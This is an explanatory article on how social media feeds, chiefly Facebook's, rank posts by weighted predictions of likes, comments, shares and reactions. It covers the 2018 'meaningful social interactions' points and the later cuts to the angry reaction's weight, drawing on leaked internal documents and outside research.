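# Comments, shares and angry reactions as ranking signals: how social media feeds came to maximise engagement, and the reforms that followed

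## How a feed is ranked and what a proxy metric is

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). Early feeds were mostly chronological, with the newest post at the top. The large platforms now rank their feeds. Software estimates how the user will respond to each post that could appear, and puts the posts with the best predicted responses first.

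Platforms rank posts using responses they can record, such as likes, comments, shares, emoji reactions and watching. The industry calls these responses engagement. They are a proxy for whether a post was worth seeing, for the user or for anyone else, which platforms cannot record directly. For more than a decade, platforms have repeatedly changed which responses count and by how much. Leaked documents and field experiments show some of what followed, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules about ranking.

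Order matters because few people reach the bottom of a feed. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2010, Facebook was already ranking posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the viewer's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and the age of the post. Engineers set all of this by hand. Facebook later replaced EdgeRank with machine learning and began predicting what the user would do, the method most platforms still use.

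### From a thousand posts to one list

Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, divided Facebook's ranking process into four elements: an inventory of available posts, signals about them, predictions, and a score. Facebook (2021) gave more detail in an engineering post about an imaginary user, Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, another friend has posted a photo of his dog, and a Page that Juan follows has shared an article about the Milky Way.

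The system first gathers all the posts since Juan's last login from the friends, Groups and Pages he is connected to. It adds older posts that he never scrolled down to and some that have since started a conversation among his friends. The average user has more than 1,000 of these candidate posts a day. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Heavier neural networks then estimate the probability that Juan will like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on, using signals such as how often he interacts with Saanvi and whether he usually prefers video to photos. The system combines these probabilities into one number per post and sorts the posts by it. A last pass breaks up runs of the same kind of post, such as several videos in a row.

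The combining step is simple arithmetic:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. The sum is the ranking score for one post in one user's feed. If the weights are points, with 1 for a like and 2 for a comment, the score is the average number of points that the post would collect from viewers like Juan.

The predictions can favour different posts. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), Juan is more likely to like the running video but more likely to comment on the Milky Way article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1 point and a share 3, and that Facebook is deciding what a comment should be worth.

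| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment is worth 2 | Score if a comment is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Milky Way article | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

At 2 points per comment, the video comes first (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.03 against 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.06). At 6 points, the article comes first. The order flips as the weight passes 3, even though Juan, the posts and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same. Real probabilities are much lower than these. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. But dividing every probability in the table by the same number would not change the order.

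Facebook's engineers saw it as an advantage that, in this kind of sum, actions a person rarely takes have little effect on the ranking because their probability is near zero. But if a rare action has a large enough weight, a small difference in its probability can decide what a user sees. The weights in the published formula can also differ between viewers, since some people express themselves more through likes than through comments.

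Other platforms rank posts in a similar way. X says the final score in its For You feed is a weighted combination of predictions from a model based on its chatbot Grok. Some systems instead use a neural network to produce the score directly. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, explain that engineers first assign a value to each past action, such as a like, a follow or a post, and then train the network on those values. Engineers therefore still decide how much a comment counts relative to a like, but they do so when preparing the training data.

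### How a company judges its own feed

Companies sort posts by a ranking score, but they use separate metrics to evaluate the ranking system and decide whether to launch a change. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021) calls these "top line" metrics. A metric used this way is a goal metric. For example, according to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's system predicts likes, comments and watching for each post, while the company's two key metrics are retention (whether users come back) and time spent.

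Ranking weights and goal metrics have different effects, though they are easy to confuse, partly because one quantity can serve as both, as Facebook's 2018 points for comments and shares did. A new weight changes what rises in the feed tomorrow, while a new goal metric changes which weights engineers want to try and which of their experiments are kept, for as long as the metric is in use.

Platforms usually decide whether to adopt a change by running an A/B test. Engineers give the change, such as a higher weight on comments, to a randomly chosen group of users, leave a comparable group on the old version, and compare the goal metric in the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, engineers can attribute any difference larger than random noise to the change. Online platforms may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year, and many last only days or weeks.

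A short A/B test can miss slow effects. Facebook found that showing people more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year, Narayanan reports. To catch such effects, some companies keep a holdout group, a set of users whom they exempt from changes for a fixed period, sometimes for years, and compare with everyone else. Twitter kept 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016, according to *Ranking by engagement* (2023). A holdout can also measure the combined effect of the dozens or hundreds of ranking changes a platform makes in a year, which no single A/B test covers. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, its feed gets worse and the main product looks better than it is.

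Some harms go undetected by both methods. An experiment of this kind relies on the assumption that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version another user gets. But if a feed damages a country's politics, Narayanan argues, it also damages them for the control group and for people who have never opened the app. Comparing the groups may then show no difference.

### Why likes and comments

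Recorded actions are far more plentiful than survey answers. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Few people will answer even a hundred surveys. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches, rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers, because they had orders of magnitude more watches to learn from.

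The feedback is also immediate. A like arrives within seconds and belongs to exactly one post. A platform may care whether a user will still be around next year, but nobody has a good way to trace that to a single post. *Ranking by engagement* similarly argues that companies often give teams short-term engagement targets, mainly because short-term engagement is easier to measure.

Engagement also matters for advertising. People who spend more time in the app see more advertisements, and recording more of their behaviour allows better targeting. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has for years warned investors that a fall in engagement could significantly harm its revenue.

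Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes both the goal and the proxy. The company wants people to see content they "enjoy and find interesting", so its models help select what they are "most likely to engage with".

The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that once people make a measure their target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Theorists have since proved versions of the law for formal models, and YouTube encountered it in practice. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. Clicks were reasonable evidence of interest until uploaders learned to attract them with sensational thumbnails. These thumbnails spread across the site, and YouTube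 switched to ranking by predicted watch time.

### Early doubts at Facebook

In 2015, Yu and Tas announced in Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* that likes, comments and shares "don't always tell us the whole story". The company had asked users to rate their feeds and found that people often valued posts they hadn't visibly responded to. Someone may want to read about a serious news event, for example, without wanting to like it. So Facebook added a signal for how long a post stayed on a user's screen. Because ten seconds on a post may mean fascination or a slow internet connection, the signal compared the time spent on one post with the time the same user spent on most others.

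This dealt with the silent reader, but it added another recorded action, and lingering on a post is at least as hard to interpret as liking it. Moehring and colleagues class the time a user dwells on a post as an ambiguous signal. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and stays for an angry video they later regret watching.

A user's stated preference is what they say they want to see, whether in a survey or through a setting. It can differ a good deal from what their actions suggest, as Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in a public note in 2018. He wrote that posts tend to attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the platform's rules, and that this is true even of posts that people later say they dislike. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree because ranking by engagement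 gives creators a reason to make such posts in the first place. The Integrity Institute inferred from his note that a feed sorted by predicted engagement should have more harmful posts near its top. It had not measured this, but pointed out that any platform could do so and publish a chart of the results.

A Facebook employee addressed the question in a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", dated 6 May 2018. It is among the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, provided to Congress. The employee answered "Probably" and remarked that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". According to Cameron and colleagues, the employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". The employee argued that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook switches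 ranking off.

Use does fall when ranking is removed, and the drop isn't just a novelty effect. *Ranking by engagement* puts the long-term gain from ranking at 1 to 9 per cent more daily users and 10 to 99 per cent more time spent. The drop is weaker evidence of what users prefer. Ranking designed to raise engagement can be expected to do so, and use could fall after its removal either because the feed is worse or because a habit has been broken.

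A test from February 2018 gives more direct evidence of what users prefer. Facebook all but turned off ranking for 0.05 per cent of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which draws on reporting by Alex Kantrowitz. Engagement fell, and users hid 50 per cent more posts, which is about the most direct way to complain in the app. These users seem to have been worse off without ranking, at least in the short run. Yet Facebook made more money from them, which counts against the view that ranking exists only to sell advertisements.

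"Is Ranking Good?" also listed harms that usage figures would miss. Because ranking hides the posts of people with whom a user has little in common, accepting a friend request has almost no downside. A friendship then no longer means "I care about you" and comes closer to "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". People post fewer personal things to such an audience, and bad content travels further through it. Other employees disagreed in the comments. In another passage from the same release of documents, quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, an employee wrote that problematic posts are often more engaging, so "ranking-by-engagement runs the risk of favoring the problematic".

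## Facebook's 2018 points for comments and shares

In January 2018, Facebook gave its News Feed a new goal of producing more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which the company measured in points. A like counted for one point, for example, and a comment of some length for 30. The documents that Haugen disclosed include notes in which employees explained how they chose the points, and later memos in which colleagues described how publishers and political parties had responded.

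### Why Facebook wanted more comments

Facebook publicly justified the change on grounds of well-being. Two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, had made the argument a month earlier in *Hard Questions* (2017), after reviewing studies of social media and mood. They concluded that reading without interacting tended to leave people feeling worse, while talking with friends tended to do them good. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students told to post or talk to friends. In Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments came to feel less lonely, less depressed and better supported. The improvements were larger when they talked with close friends.

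The review gave reasonable support for helping friends talk to each other, but much weaker support for rewarding comments in general. Several of the findings were correlations, and the benefits came mostly from one-to-one exchanges with people the user already knew. The review did not cover strangers arguing under a news article. The evidence on likes pointed the other way, since people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health in a survey.

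Facebook had a second, less publicised reason. Comments, likes and reshares all fell through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz. "Original broadcast" posts, such as the photo and paragraph someone puts up when their dog dies, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Employees feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect the growing amount of video and other professional content.

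The two reasons could support the same policy. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and said people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg, though, presented the change as a sacrifice, telling users he expected time spent and "some measures of engagement" to go down. He didn't mention that comments and reshares were already falling, or that the change was meant to reverse the decline.

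### Choosing the points in a little over a month

News Feed's managers decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions their goal, and they wanted a metric by the end of the year. CNN Business later obtained an internal note, dated 21 December 2017, on how employees had built the metric. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the employees had asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide, "in a little over one month", how much a like should count relative to a comment.

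Part of the answer came from surveys in which Facebook asked more than 69,000 people, in five of the countries where it had the most users, what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

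The other part came from experiments on people who post. Facebook arranged for some posts to get "a little more likes" and for others to get "a little more comments". Its analysts used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions on their earlier ones. Facebook had reason to measure this because its users were posting less. The results show how well a comment brings the poster back, but not how meaningful the comment was, since someone might post again because a friend was kind or because a stranger was rude.

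The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Both accounts of the RSVP rely on internal documents, and neither explains the difference. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and shares could also qualify if they included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the two people's relationship: 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

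In a hypothetical example, a photo of a new baby gets 40 likes and 2 heart reactions, all from friends. It scores 40 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 50 points if interactions between friends count in full. A news article starts an argument among strangers and gets 5 likes, 6 angry reactions and 8 significant comments. It scores 5 + 30 + 240 = 275 points, which the multiplier for strangers cuts by 70 per cent to 82.5. The article still scores higher, with 19 interactions to the photo's 42, because its eight comments are worth 72 points even after the cut.

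Facebook gave these points regardless of what a comment said, so "You are a complete idiot" was long enough to count as significant, while "Congratulations!" was too short. All the reaction emojis also started at the same value, although Facebook later reduced the angry one in steps to zero.

The scale fits the surveys rather poorly. Respondents had said that the person mattered more than the type of interaction, but the type could change the points by a factor of 30, and the published multipliers for the person changed them by a factor of just over three. A significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. Reshares, which many people cared little about, still earned 5 points, or 30 with enough text.

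Two outside researchers criticised the method when Metz described it to them. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, thought the surveys were quite limited because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that such a switch would need "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also doubted that one idea of Facebook would suit every country, and said that people in Myanmar treated it more as a news service than as a personal network.

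Facebook's spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that the company had tested the scale three times before the launch, at various strengths, on a subset of users. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", since Facebook already took likes, comments and shares into account. That is true, but a feed can change a great deal when only the weights change, as with Juan's running video and Milky Way article. The tests would have had trouble detecting the problems that came later, because a publisher has little reason to change what it posts while only a small part of its audience has the new feed.

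### From the metric to the feed

The points defined a metric that Facebook's teams were meant to raise. In the note they appear as weights for "the metric", and Hagey and Horwitz describe a system "used to measure its success". Zuckerberg had changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. A team now had a better case for launching a change if its experiment produced more long comments.

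The ranking score changed in the same direction, but its exact weights are less clear. In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those posts higher. On 2 February, the company held a webinar for publishers. An attendee's notes, Berke's *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers* (2018), describe the familiar sequence of inventory, signals, predictions and score. According to the notes, the system would now give more weight to interactions between two people than to those between a person and a Page. Berke also noted that a share was a "high weight thing".

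Predicted interactions therefore counted for more in the ranking than before. Hagey and Horwitz also report that the ranking included a prediction, which employees called downstream MSI, of the comments and shares a post would gather as people passed it on. But none of these accounts establishes that the ranking multiplied a predicted comment by 30 and a predicted like by 1. Cameron and colleagues published parts two, four and five of an internal series on the metric, but held back parts one and three because those contained sensitive information about the company. The points are good evidence of what Facebook wanted more of, but they may not be the formula it used to rank posts in people's feeds.

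In the announcement, Mosseri warned publishers that they would lose reach. He said the largest falls could come to Pages whose posts people generally don't react to or comment on, while Pages that prompted conversations between friends would be less affected. His examples of posts that would do well included a friend asking for advice on a trip and a news article "prompting lots of discussion". He also said that live videos got six times as many interactions as regular ones.

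This gave publishers an obvious way to limit their losses. Mosseri said Facebook would keep demoting the crudest version, "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. But it is hard to distinguish an article that goads people from one that simply makes them want to argue. A reader suggested in the margin of Berke's notes posting typos, since people "will comment like mad" to point them out.

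### Use and satisfaction after the launch

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked at first. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. These tests are probably the most reliable evidence of MSI's effects, assuming that Facebook ran them as ordinary A/B tests, but they show little more than that a feed designed to produce comments produced more of them than the old feed would have.

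An internal look-back from November 2019 was even more favourable. Metz reports that it called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018 and listed increases in daily users, revenue, likes and comments between users, and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The increase in time appears to contradict the August tests, possibly because the tests covered time on the whole platform and the look-back covered only time in the feed. If the look-back is right, Facebook made little of the sacrifice that Zuckerberg had announced.

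The gains weren't universal and didn't last. In April 2018, Facebook found that its reliance on MSI was "hurting" the number of daily Android users in India. Employees concluded that they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries for this change. This supports part of Zuckerman's objection. In early 2019, a year after Facebook had moved away from professional video and public posts, the ranking team decided that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, or visits to Facebook, and that ranking public content better was more promising.

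Despite these figures, many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had gone down. One memo did report an improvement in part of the feed. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that favouring reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

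The surveys suggest that the metric no longer matched people's own judgement, but they are hard to interpret beyond that. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages and mention no comparison group, so other events of that year could account for some of the dissatisfaction. People might also have disliked their feeds because the feeds had become angrier, or because they missed the videos and articles that Facebook had cut. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a company spokesperson who said research shows that "meaningful engagement with friends and family" on Facebook is better for well-being than the alternative. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover comments from strangers, for which the metric also gave points.

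### BuzzFeed and the memo on outrage

Many publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 12 per cent at ABC News and 46 per cent at Breitbart compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. Topix, a site known for its local forums, lost 53 per cent.

In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior official at Facebook to complain about which posts still did well. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that junk science, gross images and "extremely disturbing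 news" also did disproportionately well, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had an interest, since the change had reduced his company's traffic, and he was generalising from BuzzFeed's own numbers and what he had seen of other publishers. But he was objecting to one of BuzzFeed's successes, so his complaint wasn't only about wanting more reach. The mechanism he described also follows from the metric, because readers who argue below a post are interacting with one another at length, which Facebook had said it would reward.

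A team of Facebook data scientists took up Peretti's complaint in a memo, writing that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* in 2021 that any optimisation will get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track such cases down. Backstrom was conceding the problem more than denying it, but he treated the divisive posts as abuse of the system, whereas Peretti had argued that publishers who merely followed the incentive would end up making them.

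In November 2018, a Facebook employee tested the question more systematically in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks", which Metz quotes. Among posts that linked to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The author found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. They predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" while others would maximise profits at the expense of their audience's well-being. The author wrote that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission", and compared posts that draw negative comments to fast food, which people enjoy until they learn of its link with obesity.

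The finding is broader than Peretti's email, but it is still a correlation. A disturbing news event can attract both clicks and unhappy comments without one causing the other. A post that reaches more people will also tend to collect more of both, and Metz doesn't report whether the author allowed for that. The analysis also doesn't compare 2018 with earlier years, so it can't show that the pattern began with MSI. The question in the title is whether Facebook rewards outrage. The data are what one would expect if it did, but they would also fit if readers reward outrage and Facebook's ranking adds little.

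Haugen's lawyers used the finding in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, they alleged that Facebook had misled investors about MSI, which they said promoted misinformation and divisive content. Facebook's director of policy communications, Lena Pietsch, replied that the change was meant to improve people's experience through conversations between family and friends. In the same statement, which CBS News published as *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, she added that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in other countries where use of Facebook had risen.

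Both statements can be true while a feed rewards posts that draw negative comments. Zuckerberg came closer to answering the memo in October 2021, when he called it "deeply illogical" that Facebook would push angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want their advertisements next to it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Facebook wanted the anger, but the memo's author claimed that publishers could profit from negativity under the existing ranking, which could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it.

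### What political parties told Facebook

Political parties depend on reach as much as publishers do, and many run their own Pages. In an internal report of 1 April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that European parties had told them the 2018 change had "changed the nature of politics" for the worse. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists what appears to be the same document as "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

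The parties blamed the new emphasis on reshares, which they said rewarded provocative, low-quality posts. They said engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they wrote more negative ones. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties, which run sophisticated operations to spread their posts, had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

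These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. The 80 per cent figure is one team's estimate about its own posts, and the report doesn't name the party. A party that campaigns nastily also has good reason to blame an algorithm. But parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and they would know better than anyone why they had changed their posts. The report is decent evidence that party staff believed Facebook rewarded attacks and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence that Facebook did reward them.

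The *Washington Post* commissioned Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, to study Facebook posts by Poland's main parties. It described the results in an article that Stars and Stripes (2021) also carried. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. This agrees with what the parties had said about the incentive.

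But the two largest parties hadn't changed their posts as the complaint would suggest. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, the year it lost the elections and three years before MSI. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski had data only from official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology", for instance, didn't appear on its main account. The team that reported the 80 per cent figure may also have worked for another party.

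Mainstream parties in several countries also told Facebook that rewarding attacks had helped radical parties gain influence. The Polish example was Confederation, a far-right party founded in late 2018. It had 11 seats in parliament and the largest Facebook presence of any Polish party, with 664,000 followers. In one week of 2020, it published all 14 of the most popular posts by political parties. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who led its social media team, called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm" but thought his party was good at emotional messages. Its supporters were also much younger and more active than those of its rivals, which could explain some of its success regardless of ranking.

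Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, objected that lists of the most popular posts don't show what people actually see, because engagement isn't the same as reach. This is a sound objection to both the figures on Confederation and Batorski's share counts. Facebook didn't publish the reach data that would have settled the matter. Lever also said that academic research doesn't support the idea that Facebook is the primary cause of polarisation. The parties had made a more modest complaint, about which posts were worth writing.

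Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. This is weak evidence of MSI's effect, because the period starts before MSI did, during a constitutional crisis that would have raised tempers under any ranking.

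### Comparisons by outside researchers

Some researchers outside Facebook have used public posts and the responses to them to look for a shift in 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. It also cites a 2017 report, from before MSI, which found that hyper-political publishers were already especially good at making their readers angry. The new goal therefore at most strengthened an existing pattern.

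Politics could also have come to fill more of the feed without any increase in political posts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares three large changes to the feed, made in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and finds that the 2018 change altered the makeup of users' feeds the most. It removed many posts from Pages that were not political and got little engagement. Politics could therefore have taken up more of a user's feed simply because recipes and product videos had gone. The researchers infer that political posts probably survived because people argue about them, which fits Mosseri's warning about which Pages would lose the most.

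Facebook's changes may have helped local Republican parties, though Republicans had feared the opposite. In June 2018, party leaders met Facebook executives to complain about the changes. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) tracked comments, shares and reactions on the pages of more than a thousand local parties. Near the end of 2018, Republican pages began to get far more interactions than Democratic ones. The researchers think Facebook's change may have led to a doubling of the Republicans' total shares relative to the Democrats' in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often in that period.

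They also examined Twitter, where no such rise occurred. This makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though the two platforms have different users. The timing fits MSI less well, because the rise came in the autumn, months after the January launch and around the midterm elections. It may reflect a later adjustment to the ranking or something unrelated to ranking. Reuning himself wrote that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

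*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compares long-term trends in engagement with news links with the known changes in Facebook's weights. It also concludes that determining what the weights contributed would require more detailed information.

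## The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Outside researchers can rarely tell which weights Facebook used at a given time, but the documents that Haugen disclosed record the weights of the reaction emojis at several dates between 2017 and 2020. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, describes how Facebook first counted each reaction emoji as five likes and later stopped counting anger.

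### Why a reaction was worth five likes

In 2016, Facebook gave users five alternatives to the thumbs-up: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, its ranking system counted each as five likes. Choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping the like button, so Facebook saw it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Posts that drew many emojis also tended to keep people on the site. But Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions just "a little more than likes".

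Other platforms have reached similar conclusions about effort. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at which people from seven platforms compared their experience. Participants had generally found that a platform that wants users to keep coming back should give more weight to actions that take more effort, such as a reaction rather than a like. This supports a weight above 1 for reactions, but it doesn't show whether 5 is better than 2, and participants had no agreed method for working that out. Finding the best weights would take many large, long experiments, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations.

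Facebook also had a promotional reason. Merrill and Oremus report that the company tended to give very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video, for example, could get a weight of up to 600. A weight like that gets a new feature noticed, but publishers and politicians also learn from it what kind of post will spread.

Late in 2017, an employee playing "devil's advocate" asked on an internal message board whether a weight of 5 would fill the feed with controversial posts at the expense of agreeable ones. The employee compared a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes from friends, with an invented headline about one political figure punching another, which would attract angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. An employee wrote that favouring controversial posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a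 colleague replied that it was possible.

A further problem was that people used the angry face to object to posts. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public reply that users could click it to show that they disliked something. Under the weights of the time, that click counted in favour of showing them more of the same.

### The weight by date

Facebook changed the angry reaction's weight three times. The table applies each value to two invented posts with 100 likes each. One also has 60 angry reactions, and the other has 60 loves.

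| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | 100 likes and 60 angry | 100 likes and 60 loves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 340 | 340 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 190 | 190 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 220 |

These totals leave out comments, shares and the multipliers for how well people know each other. They also count reactions already received, whereas the feed uses predicted ones, but the weights apply in the same way to both.

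The posts still scored the same after the first two cuts, which made emojis in general less valuable compared with likes but treated angry and fond reactions alike. Only the last change gave angry reactions a lower value than fond ones. It did not penalise the angry post, which keeps the 100 points from its likes and loses none for having upset 60 people.

Cutting the weight of every emoji also made comments count for more relative to reactions. If a long comment kept the 30 points it had under MSI, it equalled 6 reactions when each counted for 5 points and 20 when each counted for 1.5. A post that people argued about could therefore rise in the ranking relative to one that they only reacted to.

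### What Facebook's researchers found in 2019

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists compared reactions to different kinds of health content and civic content, the company's name for posts about politics, elections and social issues. Angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, misinformation about politics and health, toxic political posts and anti-vaccination posts. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on such posts. In April, an employee had written that political figures were "weaponizing" the angry reaction, though the employee and colleagues conceded that they didn't have much evidence yet.

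The finding is a correlation, as was the 2018 memo's on outrage and clicks, but here a correlation is enough to cause harm. If the ranking system gives points for predicted anger, and anger is more common on false posts, then false posts get more of those points than other posts on the same subjects, regardless of why they make people angry. Merrill and Oremus don't report how much more common the angry reactions were, so the documents show the direction of the effect but not its size.

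"Haha" was also hard to interpret, because people used it both to laugh with an author and to laugh at them, and Facebook gave it the same weight either way. A December 2019 note quoted by Metz warned that people in Myanmar saw the laughing face as insulting on posts that weren't jokes. It included a Burmese cartoon about someone whose education had been deferred for reacting "Haha" to every post by the person in charge.

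### Demoting angry posts, and scores without a limit

Facebook first acted specifically against anger in April 2019, when it introduced a mechanism to demote posts that received disproportionately many angry reactions. It did not change the weight of the angry reaction. A demotion lowers a post's ranking score but leaves the post on the platform.

This mechanism used the share of responses that were angry. If a post gets 60 angry reactions and 100 likes, more than a third of the people who clicked were angry. With 5,000 likes instead, about 1 in 84 were. The weight gives both posts the same points for anger, but a rule about proportions could demote only the first. The documents don't make clear where Facebook used the mechanism, how it worked or what effect it had. Cameron and colleagues list a launch note called "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers",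 which may describe this mechanism or a later one. The title suggests that the mechanism in the note relied on the predicted probability of an angry reaction.

The weight given to angry reactions counteracted the demotion. In April 2019, when a reaction was still worth four likes, the first of these posts would have had 340 points. Halving its score would have left 170, more than the 100 it would have earned if the 60 angry people had not reacted.

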